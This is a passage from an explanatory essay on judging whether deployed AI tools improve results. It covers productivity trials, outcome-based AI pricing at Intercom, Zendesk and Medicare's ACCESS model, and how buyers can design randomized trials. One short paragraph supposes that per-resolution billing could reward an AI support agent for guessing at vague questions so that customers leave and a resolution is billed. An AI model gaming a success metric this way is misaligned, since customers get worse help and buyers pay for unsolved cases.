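Colorado's tool had learned from experienced adjudicators, much as the support assistant had learned from top agents. Their results may have differed because of who used them. Colorado tested its tool on eight fairly experienced people, who already knew most of what it could suggest, and the two who seemed to benefit had been writing weaker drafts. METR's programmers knew their projects even better. At Alibaba, the agents with the best previous ratings did worse with an assistant. These results suggest that a tool that passes on good workers' knowledge mainly helps people who lack it.

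The pattern has exceptions. In METR's second trial, returning participants seemed to gain more from AI than new ones, though the intervals overlap and METR distrusts both estimates. Swedish radiologists were also experts, but the software removed the second reading for most women. This saved the radiologists time rather than adding to their knowledge, so it was useful regardless of how much they already knew.

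Removing a step is a surer way to save time than producing a draft that somebody must check. Suppose writing a questionnaire from scratch takes *w* minutes and reading an AI draft takes *r* minutes. A share *q* of the drafts are good enough to send, and the adjudicator throws the others away and starts again. The average time with the tool is

*r* + (1 − *q*) × *w*

which is less than *w* only if *q* is greater than *r*/*w*. If writing takes ten minutes and reading takes three, more than 30% of the drafts must be usable before the tool saves any time. Colorado's adjudicators sent 22% of the drafts unchanged. They could repair most of the others without starting again, which lowers the threshold, and the near-zero saving suggests that they were close to it.

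For good output to improve results, someone also has to act on it. When a Swedish radiologist saw a suspicious mammogram, the clinic called the woman back for more tests. Taobao's agents could explain a problem sooner, but they still could not offer a refund that the rules forbade. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had access to accurate answers but seldom looked at them.

Old trials can mislead once models improve. By the same formula, raising the share of usable drafts from 20% to 50% turns a loss of one minute per questionnaire into a gain of two. The Colorado trial used an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and the same trial today might well show a saving. Better drafts can also do harm if staff who have seen many good ones stop reading carefully. The comparison group changes too, since many people in it now use AI for tasks they once did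 by hand.

The evidence for the successes is also dated. The support assistant used a version of GPT-3, and its gains might be larger with a modern model, or smaller now that novices already know how to use a chatbot. Radiologists in the Swedish trial read the last mammograms in December 2022, and three years passed before anyone could report the interval cancers. A clinic that buys a later version of the software today can't wait that long, but it can check within months whether its own radiologists find as many cancers as those in the trial, with as few false alarms. It can also keep counting interval cancers in case the new version misses tumours that the old one caught.

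## What do "pay per outcome" AI contracts pay for?

Some companies promise to charge for AI only when it succeeds. But the contract has to define success, and vendors often choose an event their own software can record, such as a customer leaving a chat. That event may not mean the customer's problem was solved, and it can't show that the AI caused the outcome. Medicare's new outcome payments for technology-supported care use better measures, but they also don't account for what would have happened without the technology.

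The accounting firm Deloitte describes four kinds of pricing in *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product*. A customer may pay for each success, pay more when the success rate is higher, pay a fixed fee with refunds or bonuses, or buy successes in advance, sometimes without a refund for unused ones. Deloitte's examples of success include resolving a support ticket, preventing an error and processing a set volume of data. Processing data is an output, but preventing an error is an effect, and counting prevented errors requires estimating how many would have happened otherwise.

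### When Intercom counts a problem as resolved

Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions by chat and email. As Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a page on the company's help site, Intercom charges $0.99 for a *resolution*, at most once per conversation. A customer can confirm a resolution by replying something like "that helped". Intercom also assumes a resolution if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

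A customer who stops replying may have fixed the problem, given up, or decided to phone instead. Sher says Intercom charges when a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and leaves.

Buyers have some protection. Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. It charges nothing if Fin passes customers to staff because they asked for a person or Fin detected frustration, or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer ignored. Buyers can open the conversations they paid for and set a hard limit on usage. They also avoid paying for software that nobody uses, as they easily can when a vendor charges for each employee with access.

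The protection has gaps. The refund rule covers customers who return to the same conversation, but Sher does not mention those who phone or start a new one. Fin can detect frustration only if the customer shows it, and many people leave without complaining. Intercom may also charge when a customer has asked for a person. If the buyer has set Fin to collect information before a transfer and the customer stops replying at that point, the conversation counts as resolved. But Sher also writes on the same page that Intercom doesn't charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human agent, so a buyer would need to find out which rule applies.

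Intercom also charges $0.99 for some transfers to staff. For example, it charges when Fin follows a procedure the buyer wrote, collecting an order number and photographs of a damaged parcel and then passing the case to the claims team. The charge is defensible because this may save the team time, but the customer is still waiting for a refund. If Fin transfers the same customer under the buyer's general escalation rules, Intercom charges nothing, so the bill depends partly on where the buyer wrote the instruction.

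For sales enquiries, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin classifies a prospect as meeting the buyer's criteria and, for example, books a call. The prospect doesn't have to buy anything. Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin rejects a prospect, so although the buyer sets the criteria, Intercom earns about ten times as much when Fin accepts one.

These rules can also give a vendor a financial reason to have its product guess. When a question is vague, Fin can guess at an answer or ask what the customer means. If the customer then leaves, Intercom earns $0.99 if Fin guessed and nothing if it asked. There is no evidence that Intercom has designed Fin to guess, and buyers who noticed it guessing might stop using it.

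### The price of an added solution

Suppose Fin handles 10,000 conversations and Intercom bills 6,000 of them as resolutions, for $5,940. If a fifth of those 6,000 customers left without a solution, the buyer got 4,800 solutions at about $1.24 each. If 30% of those 4,800 problems would have been solved without Fin, perhaps because the customer would have found the right help article, Fin added 3,360 solutions at about $1.77 each.

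In general, the price of an added solution is

$0.99 ÷ ((1 − *u*) × (1 − *a*))

where *u* is the share of billed cases that were not solved and *a* is the share of solved cases that would have been solved anyway.

| Billed cases not solved | None solved anyway | 30% solved anyway | 60% solved anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.99 | $1.41 | $2.48 |
| 20% | $1.24 | $1.77 | $3.09 |
| 40% | $1.65 | $2.36 | $4.13 |

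The invoice shows neither share. A buyer can estimate the first by contacting a random sample of billed customers, but needs a comparison group to estimate the second.

Even $1.77 may be a bargain if the alternative is paying staff. Suppose that without Fin, employees would have solved the 3,360 added cases and the 1,200 unsolved ones at $5 each. Fin then adds no solutions, but it saves $22,800 of staff time for a fee of $5,940. The buyer comes out $16,860 ahead, before counting any business lost from the 1,200 customers who were left without help and whom Intercom wrongly counts as satisfied. If those losses average more than about $14 per customer, the buyer loses money on the contract.

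### How other vendors define success

Zendesk, a rival of Intercom, waits longer before it counts a success. According to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a chat must be inactive for 72 hours, which gives customers time to come back, and an AI evaluation must find that the agent's response was relevant. But a relevant answer may not solve the customer's problem if the company's rules prevent a solution, as at Alibaba.

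Buyers complained about Zendesk's counting when it introduced this kind of billing. In May 2024, a customer with 14 support agents wrote on the forum page *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* that an old bot was now showing about 1,300 resolutions in 30 days, while the customer's monthly allowance was 210. The customer considered many of the resolutions false and expected to pay over $10,000 more a year for an unchanged bot. One customer's account doesn't show how common false resolutions were.

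Zendesk has since tightened its definitions. According to its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, in May 2026 it began to separate "contained" resolutions from "verified" ones, which need additional signals that the result was complete and satisfactory. *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge*, a note from the market research firm Forrester, describes customers as paying for verified resolutions. Also in May 2026, Zendesk (2026) gave buyers a table of the tickets it had counted.

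Salesforce also sells AI for customer service. Its *AI Customer Service Automation in Australia* defines the resolution rate, for buyers comparing products, as the share of enquiries that AI handles from first contact to completion without human intervention. This is a performance measure, not a billing rule. Salesforce distinguishes it from *deflection*, which means steering customers to help articles before they open a case. Zendesk may count some shared help articles as resolutions, so the two companies could score the same conversation differently.

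| Vendor | Who decides that a case is resolved? | Can the buyer check? | Is there a comparison group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | The customer, or Intercom's rules if the customer goes quiet | Yes, by opening billed conversations | No |
| Zendesk | The customer's feedback and an AI evaluation | Yes, through a table of counted tickets | No |
| Salesforce (measure only) | Not specified in the definition | Not specified in the definition | No |

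Checking a transcript is useful because it can reveal that Fin gave the wrong instructions for resetting a router. But the transcript ends when the customer stops typing, so when the instructions look right, there is no record of whether the router worked afterwards.

Zendesk warns in *Automated resolution rate* that tools may define "resolved" differently, which can inflate reported performance. A lower price per resolution can therefore be a worse deal. If a vendor charges $1.15 per resolution and really solves 95% of the cases it bills, each solved case costs $1.21. Fin charges less per resolution in the example above, but only 80% of its billed cases were solved, so each solved case cost $1.24.

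### How Medicare pays for technology-supported care

Medicare defines success more strictly in its ACCESS model, a voluntary ten-year programme that began on 5 July 2026. Participating organizations help patients manage conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression, often through apps, connected devices and AI. In *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, Sutton and Shiff (2025), two officials at CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explain that the payments reward health outcomes instead of required activities. An organization can use software, nurses or both, as long as it follows the medical and safety rules.

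CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the current rates and targets, which apply until the end of 2027. The maximum payment for a patient's first year is $180 for chronic pain or for depression and anxiety, $360 for early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, and $420 for more serious ones such as diabetes. For a $360 patient, Medicare's share is $288, and the patient owes the rest unless the organization waives it. Medicare pays $24 a month until it has paid half its share, then withholds the other $144 until it knows the results.

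To keep the full amount, an organization needs at least half of its patients to complete the year and meet every required target. A patient with high blood pressure, for example, must finish with a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) below 130, or at least 15 points lower than at the start, and may also have targets for weight, cholesterol and blood sugar. Requiring every target makes the rule stricter than "half" suggests, at least for patients with several conditions. If a patient has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of four targets, the chance of meeting all four is only 41%.

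Some requirements reward only reporting. Organizations must submit kidney test results for patients with diabetes or kidney disease, but the results don't affect payment. CMS says this is because the diseases progress too differently from one patient to another and doctors don't agree enough on a suitable target.

An organization loses part of its payment if fewer than 50% of its patients succeed. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* sets the payment by dividing the share of successful patients by 50%, so an organization with 40% receives 80% of the full amount. The deduction can't exceed half of the full amount.

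Suppose an organization has 100 patients for whom Medicare would pay $288 each, or $28,800 in total. Between 25 and 50 successes, each extra success is worth $576. Outside that range, extra successes earn nothing. An organization with no successes would still keep $14,400, although CMS could remove it from the programme. An organization that had reached 50 would have no immediate financial reason to help its remaining patients, though its published results and the prospect of a higher threshold would give it some incentive. CMS plans to raise the threshold with each year of participation, but it is 50% for everyone until the end of 2027.

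A second deduction applies if more than 10% of patients receive certain substitute services from other Medicare providers. For example, a patient in a back pain programme might go elsewhere for a new physiotherapy assessment. If only 80% of patients avoid such services, the organization receives 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, of the full amount. This deduction can't exceed 25%, and CMS applies only the larger of the two deductions. The rule discourages organizations from collecting a fee while another provider does the work. It could also lead them to discourage visits that patients need, though patients can still go and Medicare still pays the other provider.

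Organizations must submit each patient's starting measurements within 60 days of enrolment, or Medicare removes the patient from the programme. They then report every quarter and must submit final results by day 425. A missing final result counts as a failure, as does a patient who drops out or loses contact. Intercom, by contrast, counts a customer who stops responding after an answer as a success.

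CMS originally required final results at the end of the year, even for patients who had met their targets earlier, to make sure that the improvement lasted. Under the current terms, organizations can submit final results from day 275 for heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, and from day 185 for pain, depression and anxiety. The success still counts if the patient later gets worse, so a patient whose depression lifts after six months and returns by the end of the year can help the organization earn its full payment.

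This also gives organizations some choice over which measurement to use. Blood pressure varies from day to day, and a reading stays valid for 15 days, so an organization that measures often could submit its final results just after a low reading. It must keep reporting afterward, and CMS can use the later figures in audits, which may discourage the practice.

### Paying for improvement without a comparison group

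Payment under ACCESS mostly depends on how much each patient's measurement changes from the start, or on whether it finishes below a fixed limit. Neither measures the organization's effect. People often enrol when their readings are unusually high, so some will improve through regression to the mean. Others will improve because their family doctor prescribes a new drug. Patients whose condition is already under control can count as successes if they stay that way, although the organization usually earns only half the first-year rate for them. An organization can receive full payment without having any effect if half of its patients would have met their targets anyway.

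Measuring each patient against their own starting point still has advantages. If everyone had to reach a blood pressure of 130, organizations would want to avoid patients who started at 170. Requiring a 15-point drop makes those patients more attractive. Organizations still have a reason to avoid sicker patients, though, because the payment is the same however ill the patient is, a concern the consulting firm McDermott+ raises in *Assessing ACCESS*.

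When an organization checks whether someone can join part of the ACCESS programme, CMS randomly assigns one eligible person in ten to a control group. People in this group can't join that part of the programme for a year, but they keep their normal Medicare benefits. CMS will use the group to judge whether ACCESS improves care and saves money, but not to decide what each organization earns.

There is a good statistical reason for this. Suppose 500 eligible people apply to one organization, so 450 join and 50 go into the control group. If about half of each group would meet their targets, the estimated effect has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. With a margin that wide, CMS could easily mistake a good organization for a useless one, or the reverse. With 10,000 applicants, the margin falls to about 3 points. CMS could avoid the problem by combining the control groups of many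 organizations to estimate how many patients would meet their targets anyway, and then setting the payment threshold well above that figure. To do so, it would need to measure the control patients' blood pressure and other results, which the participating organizations don't submit.

CMS is already expanding the programme. On 16 September 2026, Vaidya (2026) reported in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that it would add the lung disease COPD, substance use disorder and help with quitting smoking. Landi (2026), in *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*, adds that officials are interested in getting other insurers to adopt similar payments. The first patients had joined only ten weeks before Vaidya's report, and no final results could arrive before January 2027, so CMS could not yet have known whether the payments worked. It may still have good reasons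 to offer these services quickly.

### What buyers say about outcome contracts

Outcome payments are already common in digital health. *Employers increasingly tie digital health payments to outcomes, PHTI survey finds* (Gleeson, 2026) describes a survey of 321 people who buy digital health products for employers, health plans and health systems. Most of the employers and health plans tied payments to clinical and financial outcomes. This suggests that buyers can negotiate such terms, but the outcomes they pay for may not have been caused by the product. For example, an employer's medical costs may fall after it buys a diabetes app because a few very ill employees have left.

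For *Outcome-Based Contracting*, Finkenstadt and Cummins (2026) asked people who manage contracts how these agreements work in practice. They interviewed 14 senior managers in eight countries, held discussions with 34 US procurement leaders, and presented their findings to 62 acquisition executives. They also ran a survey, which had 281 respondents according to their conference slides, *Outcome-based Contracting*.

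Contracts that pay only for outcomes were rare. Nearly all the international interviewees preferred to cover the supplier's basic costs and add a payment for results. One described a deal where a supplier that creates $100 of value keeps $20 and the client keeps $80. This gives both sides a reason to increase the value, but they have to agree on how much the supplier created. If costs fall by $100 but would have fallen by $60 anyway, the supplier created only $40 of value, so a $20 payment gives it 50% of that value instead of 20%.

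Interviewees often lacked reliable figures from before the contract, which made the targets arbitrary. Vague definitions of success were the most common source of disputes. Suppliers also charged more to cover the risk of not being paid, or bid too low and hoped for luck. Smaller suppliers struggled to wait for payment, and many buyers' budgets could not easily handle bills that varied with results. In the companion report *Outcome-Based Contracting in U.S. Government*, Finkenstadt and Cummins (2026) add that many contractors have little experience with such agreements either.

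They think the largest barrier is a lack of people who can manage the relationship after both sides sign. That is plausible, since somebody has to settle disputes about unexpected events and disappointing figures. But their institute was co-founded by contract management associations, and they recommend the institute's own competency standard as a starting point for training. They also acknowledge that there is too little data on how these contracts perform for thorough long-term studies. Their research is therefore stronger evidence about the difficulties people encounter than about whether outcome contracts produce better results.

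Drawing on a 2026 article by the legal scholar Tillipman, they argue that an agency using a vendor's proprietary AI to judge whether a contract has succeeded needs the right to question and reject that judgment. Otherwise, the agency may be unable to find out why the software counted something as a success. A company that pays for an AI agent's resolutions when an AI evaluation approves them needs the same right.

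The Federation of American Scientists' *Outcome-Based Contracting Reorients Government IT Acquisition Around Public Value and Mission Results* recommends defining success "in operational terms, not artifact delivery". The F-35 fighter programme shows why this matters. Finkenstadt and Cummins cite a 2025 finding by GAO, the congressional watchdog, that the programme paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in incentive fees while they consistently delivered engines and aircraft late. Contractors could earn part of the on-time delivery fee for aircraft up to 60 days late. By July 2024, the programme had begun provisionally accepting 174 aircraft without combat-capable software. In early 2025, about 52% of the main version's fleet was fit for its missions, against a target of 80%.

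Rolls-Royce's engine contracts are a more encouraging example. Under "Power by the Hour", airlines pay for the hours their engines run instead of for each repair, so Rolls-Royce earns nothing from an engine that is out of service. A 2012 study of 305 engines, which Finkenstadt and Cummins also cite, found that this kind of contract was associated with 25% to 40% greater reliability. The maker largely controls how reliable an engine is, and an airline can easily tell whether the engine runs. A support chatbot's vendor has less control over whether customers get what they need, and the buyer often can't tell from the chat whether they did.

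## How would a buyer test whether a deployed AI system improves results?

A buyer can give the system to a randomly chosen part of its organization, count the same outcome in the groups with and without it, and judge the difference by a rule it wrote down beforehand. The calculations are fairly simple, but keeping the two groups separate while people do their work is harder, and this often limits which kinds of test are possible.

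Suppose a software company wants to know whether an assistant that drafts replies for its support staff reduces the number of customers who have to write again about the same problem. The table lists the decisions in one possible plan, in the order the company would make them.

| Step | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the outcome and who bears it | Share of customers who make contact again about the same problem within 14 days; customers bear it |
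| 2. Record a baseline | That share for each team over the previous three months, 20% on average |
| 3. Choose the comparison | Usual work with the tools staff already have |
| 4. Choose what to randomize | Whole teams |
| 5. Set the horizon | One month of new cases, then 14 days of follow-up for the last of them |
| 6. Add guardrail measures | Formal complaints and refunds promised in error |
| 7. Fix the pass rule | The 95% confidence interval shows a reduction, and neither guardrail measure exceeds its limit |
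| 8. Run and analyse | Keep every team in its assigned group, including teams that ignored the assistant |

### Outcome, baseline and comparison

If the company had chosen handling time, which measures only its own staff's time, it could have approved an assistant that saves staff a minute per case but leaves customers to write again. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) advises choosing measures that fit the job. For a diagnostic aid, it suggests looking beyond accuracy to patient outcomes such as readmissions, and comparing the whole decision process with and without the model.

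The company should count repeat contacts from its own records, including phone calls and emails. If the assistant also labels each problem, the company shouldn't use those labels to decide whether two contacts concern the same problem. A version of the assistant that used finer categories would label some repeat contacts as new problems, and they wouldn't be counted as repeats.

The company needs baseline figures as well as a comparison group. Baseline figures show how common repeat contacts are and how much teams differ, and both numbers are needed to work out how large the trial should be. According to UK government guidance, baseline data also make a randomized estimate more precise, so a smaller trial may be enough. Alibaba recorded four weeks of work before switching on its assistant, and Ni and colleagues used those records to check that the two groups were similar at the start.

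The comparison group should work as it would if the company had not bought the system. At Alibaba, both groups kept their searchable library of standard replies, so the trial measured what the assistant added to it. If the software company's staff already use a public chatbot, banning it in the comparison group for the trial would make the assistant look better than it is. It is also fairer to compare the system with current practice than with perfection because, as Ho and colleagues point out, people make errors and have biases too.

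### Cases, workers or teams

A test usually needs the fewest cases when it randomizes them individually. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) describes one such trial in Switzerland. Placement officers entered each eligible case into the placement tool, which immediately assigned it to a group, so officers could not choose which cases to enter based on their assignments. However, officers had already screened the cases for eligibility, and the trial data do not include those they screened out, which makes it harder to judge how typical the remaining cases were.

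Cases work well as the unit of assignment when handling one has little influence on others, but in support work it often does. Alibaba's agents handled 2.7 chats at once on average. If only half of an agent's chats had come with suggestions, the agent could have reused a good suggestion in the other chats, making the assistant look less useful than it was. The agent might also have neglected the chats without suggestions, making the assistant look more useful than it was.

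Alibaba randomized individual agents. They worked independently, and 84% of the platform's agents worked from home, so they probably had few chances to pass on what they learned. Where colleagues sit together and share templates, a buyer should randomize whole teams. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way people influence each other, and logging who uses AI in both groups.

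Staff may also resist working without the tool. Some programmers held back tasks from METR's second trial, so METR has considered randomizing programmers instead of tasks. That would remove most of the reason to hold back tasks, but it would give less precise results and discourage more of the people who dislike working without AI from taking part.

If everybody must have access, the company can randomize encouragement, such as training or reminders, as the UK guidance suggests. This requires many cases. If using the assistant lowers repeat contacts by two percentage points, and reminders raise usage by 20 points, the two groups will differ by only 0.4 points. The company would need about 156,000 cases in each group to detect that, and more after allowing for differences between teams.

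### How many cases the test needs

The company hopes to cut repeat contacts from 20% to 18%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none (the two-sided error), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the two-point fall if it is real (the *power*). If it randomizes cases, the number it needs in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

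where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% error and 0.84 from the 80% power. That gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1476) ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,000 cases per group.

Cases from the same team tend to have similar results, so 200 cases from one team tell the company less than 200 cases from 200 teams. If the company randomizes teams, it must multiply *n* by the *design effect*,

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

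where *m* is the number of cases per team and *ρ*, the *intra-team correlation*, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between teams. With 200 cases per team and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is 2.99, and the company needs about 18,000 cases in each group. A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but at a 20% rate it means that teams' underlying rates have a standard deviation of four percentage points, twice the effect the company is looking for.

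| Fall in repeat contacts from 20% to | Cases per group, randomizing cases | Cases per group, randomizing teams of 200 | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 24,600 | 73,600 | 368 |
| 18% | 6,000 | 18,000 | 90 |
| 17% | 2,600 | 7,800 | 39 |
| 16% | 1,400 | 4,300 | 22 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes a trial roughly four times the size, so the company should first decide how much improvement would justify the price. A vendor's forecast is a poor basis for sizing the trial, because an optimistic forecast leads to a trial too small to detect a more modest benefit.

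Running the trial for longer has a limited benefit because a team's cases never count for more than 1/*ρ* independent ones, which is 100 here. With 2,000 cases per team instead of 200, the company would still need 63 teams in each group. Adjusting for teams' earlier rates helps more. If those rates explain half of the differences between teams, the adjustment lowers the multiplier to about two, and 60 teams per group are enough with only 200 cases each.

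*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a much stricter error rate of 0.5% for new claims about what AI causes, though it allows a less strict one for very large trials registered in advance. The stricter standard would raise the 6,000 cases to about 10,200. A company choosing software for itself can reasonably accept more risk than researchers trying to establish a general fact. The guidelines also warn that testing whether an effect differs between groups of people takes about four times as many cases. A trial just large enough to measure the average effect could easily miss harm like that among Alibaba's best agents.

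### Alternating periods

A company with only 42 teams can't put 90 in each group, but each team can work with the assistant for one month and without it for another. The company then compares every team with itself. Magesh and colleagues alternated weeks in Colorado for this reason, since their adjudicators differed so much that comparing separate groups would have required too many people. The multiplier becomes

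1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* − *m* × *η*

where *m* is now the number of cases per team in each period, and *η* is the correlation between cases that the same team handles in different periods. If *η* is 0.008, the multiplier falls from 2.99 to 1.39, and 42 teams with 200 cases a month are enough. If teams' rates vary a lot from month to month, *η* is lower and the advantage shrinks.

Alternation also suits systems that affect everyone at once, such as software that sets the order in which a call centre answers customers. The company should choose at random which teams start with the system, or which days it runs, because a fixed pattern may coincide with another difference, such as busier Mondays.

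The main weakness of an alternating trial is that people retain what they learn from the assistant. The support agents that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied still worked faster during outages than they had before they got their assistant. This would improve results in the months without the assistant and hide part of its benefit. The company could leave a gap between periods, but a week isn't long enough for people to forget what they learned in a month. If the assistant is meant to teach, it is better to compare separate groups with and without it.

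Staff may also leave difficult cases until the assistant returns. The company can keep this from distorting the results by assigning each case to the period in which the customer first wrote, regardless of when staff answer it. It should also count repeat contacts about the case in that period.

### Staggered rollout

Many companies introduce software gradually because they can't train everyone at once. If a company picks the order of teams at random, the teams still waiting are a fair comparison group for those that have started. Every team eventually gets the software, which makes this design easier to defend to staff and unions.

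Managers can spoil a staggered rollout as a test by giving the tool to struggling teams first, because those teams would probably have improved anyway. When the order isn't random, an analyst has to assume that early and late teams would have followed the same trend without the tool. Earlier records can make that assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

Analysts can also choose the wrong comparison group once many teams have started using the assistant. Suppose the assistant lowers a team's rate of repeat contacts by one point in the first month and by a total of three points in the second. Team A starts in February and team B in March. Between February and March, A's rate falls by two more points and B's by one. An analyst who uses A as the comparison group for B will wrongly conclude that the assistant raised B's rate by one point. Comparing B only with teams that have not yet started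 avoids this mistake.

A staggered rollout shows little about later effects because the comparison ends when the last team starts. Vendors may also update the model during the rollout, so early and late teams may have used different products. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises fixing the version for the length of a trial. If the vendor can't do that, the company should at least record the date of every update.

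If managers reject any random assignment, the UK guidance suggests using the system only for cases above a fixed cut-off, such as a risk score of 70, and comparing those just above it with those just below. The result applies only to cases near the cut-off, and it is unreliable if staff can change a score to move a case across it.

### A permanent holdout

Alibaba gave its assistant to every agent the day after the four-week trial ended, so nobody could tell from that trial whether the gains lasted. If Alibaba had kept a holdout group of agents without the assistant, it could have compared the two groups for longer.

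The company can hold out a small share of cases, but the smaller the share, the more cases it needs in total. If 5% of cases go without the assistant, detecting the two-point difference takes about 66,000 cases, including 3,300 held out, compared with 12,000 in an equal split. These figures assume that the company can hold out individual cases. The company could collect the 66,000 cases over a year of normal work. If the assistant does prevent two repeat contacts per hundred cases, the holdout would lead to about 66 extra repeat contacts.

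This design suits a high-volume service whose software keeps changing, but the changes make the result harder to interpret. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) call long-term holdouts the gold standard for measuring long-term effects. They also note that companies often keep changing the product outside the holdout group. The comparison then measures the combined effect of all the versions. The software company can learn whether having the assistant has been worthwhile, but not which update helped.

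Holdouts can also become harder to maintain over time. Held-out staff may borrow a colleague's login or move to another team, and after a few years most people may have forgotten how to work without the tool. If the system turns out to prevent serious harm, withholding it becomes hard to justify. The company should therefore decide in advance when it would end the holdout.

### Time, observation and missing results

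A trial has to last long enough for staff to learn the tool and for enthusiasm to fade. At Pinterest, notification badges raised daily use by 7% at first and 2.5% later, according to a blog post cited by Sigerson and colleagues. Usage of Alibaba's assistant, however, was still rising after four weeks.

The result can also depend on the time window in which the outcome is measured. Ni and colleagues found that when Alibaba's best agents used the assistant, more customers came back within ten minutes, but contacts between ten minutes and three days did not clearly change. A company that looked only at later contacts could have missed the problem. Recording the time of every contact takes little effort and lets analysts check several windows, as long as the pass rule specifies one.

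People who know they are in a trial may work more carefully, as may have happened in Colorado. If both groups do so equally, the comparison is still fair, but the assistant will have less to improve. The Swiss refugee trial was double-blind, which helps prevent such reactions, but support staff will know whether they have an assistant. The company can reduce the problem by using records it collects anyway and running the trial during ordinary work for at least several weeks.

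Missing results can bias a comparison even when the groups were assigned at random. In the Swiss trial, 50 of the first 2,050 cases, or 2.4%, lacked complete data. If the software company lost track of the same share of customers, the most extreme pattern of losses could create or hide a difference of 2.4 points, which is more than the effect it is looking for. Customers who cancel are a particular problem because they will never write again, so a simple count would treat them as satisfied. The company should report cancellations separately for each group and treat a rise as a warning.

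### The pass rule and the analysis

A 1993 US law requires federal agencies to set performance goals and report on them. Ho and colleagues cite commentators who observed that agencies learned to choose goals they could be sure of meeting. A buyer can make the same mistake after a purchase, when the managers who chose the system want it to succeed. The buyer should write its rule for judging the system before the trial and base it on what an improvement is worth.

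If a buyer required an *estimated* fall of at least two points, a system that truly achieves two points would fail about half the time, because chance makes the estimate too low as often as too high. The company instead requires the confidence interval to exclude zero. A stricter buyer could require the whole interval to lie above half a point, which would take a larger trial.

The company must also decide when to check the results. If it checks five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the results pass the usual 5% threshold, the chance of finding an effect when there is none rises to about 14%. Stricter thresholds for early checks can prevent this, and the company should plan some early checks in case the assistant does serious harm. Guardrail measures, which track possible harms, raise a similar problem. With ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the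 chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Two or three measures that would change the company's decision are more useful than a long list.

Suppose 18.3% of customers contact the company again in the teams with the assistant and 20.1% do so in the other teams, with about 18,000 cases in each group. The reduction is 1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.2, so the assistant passes if the guardrail measures are within their limits. An analyst who forgot that the company had randomized teams rather than individual cases would report an interval from 1.0 to 2.6, which is too narrow.

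The main analysis should include teams that were given the assistant but ignored it. If analysts drop them, they compare keen teams with a mixture of keen and reluctant ones, and the keen teams may have done better even without it. The effect of using the assistant is also worth estimating, since it may show that better training would help.

### Tools bought to save money

A company that buys an assistant to save money, and is content if customers do no worse, needs a *non-inferiority test*. This checks whether the outcome could have worsened by more than a margin fixed in advance. The Swedish breast screening trial used such a test for interval cancers.

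A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out harm. With 500 cases in each group and a repeat-contact rate of 20%, the confidence interval for the difference extends about five percentage points either way. A trial of that size could find no significant difference even if the assistant caused several more customers in every hundred to contact support again.

The company should base the margin on costs. If the assistant saves $0.30 per case after its fee, and each extra repeat contact costs $15 in staff time and lost business, a rise of two percentage points in repeat contacts (0.30 ÷ 15) would cancel the saving. The company might set the margin at one point, which would preserve at least half the saving. This calculation includes only the company's money. If customers lose more than the company does, the margin should be tighter, and for some harms no saving justifies any increase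 the company could reasonably detect.

If the assistant truly makes no difference, the number of cases needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the usual rate and *d* is the margin. With a rate of 20% and a margin of one point, that is about 25,000 cases, or four times as many as the company needed to detect a two-point improvement. The assistant passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for the *increase* in repeat contacts is below one point. For example, an estimated increase of 0.4 points with an interval from −0.3 to 1.1 would just fail.

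The company must also show, in a second test, that the saving is real. If the two tests are independent and each has 80% power, a good assistant passes both only 64% of the time, so the company may want higher power for each.

Carelessness in running a trial usually makes a system's effect look smaller. This protects buyers in an ordinary trial, but it can help a bad system pass a non-inferiority test, which only requires that the system not be much worse than the alternative. If half the staff never open the assistant, or the comparison group secretly uses it, the two groups will look alike even if the assistant harms customers. The company should therefore check that staff used the assistant, and that the result holds when it estimates the effect of using the assistant rather than just having access to it.

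Small losses can also add up. If each new version can pass while being one point worse than the last, five updates could raise repeat contacts by five points. Comparing each version with work done without the assistant, perhaps through a holdout, prevents this.

### When the outcome takes years

The software company may care most about whether customers renew their contracts two years later. It can't wait that long to choose an assistant, so it needs a surrogate, an earlier measure that predicts renewal.

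In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test. In simplified form, once the surrogate *S* is known, knowing whether a person received the treatment *A* must add nothing to the prediction of the later outcome *Y*:

E[*Y* | *S*, *A*] = E[*Y* | *S*]

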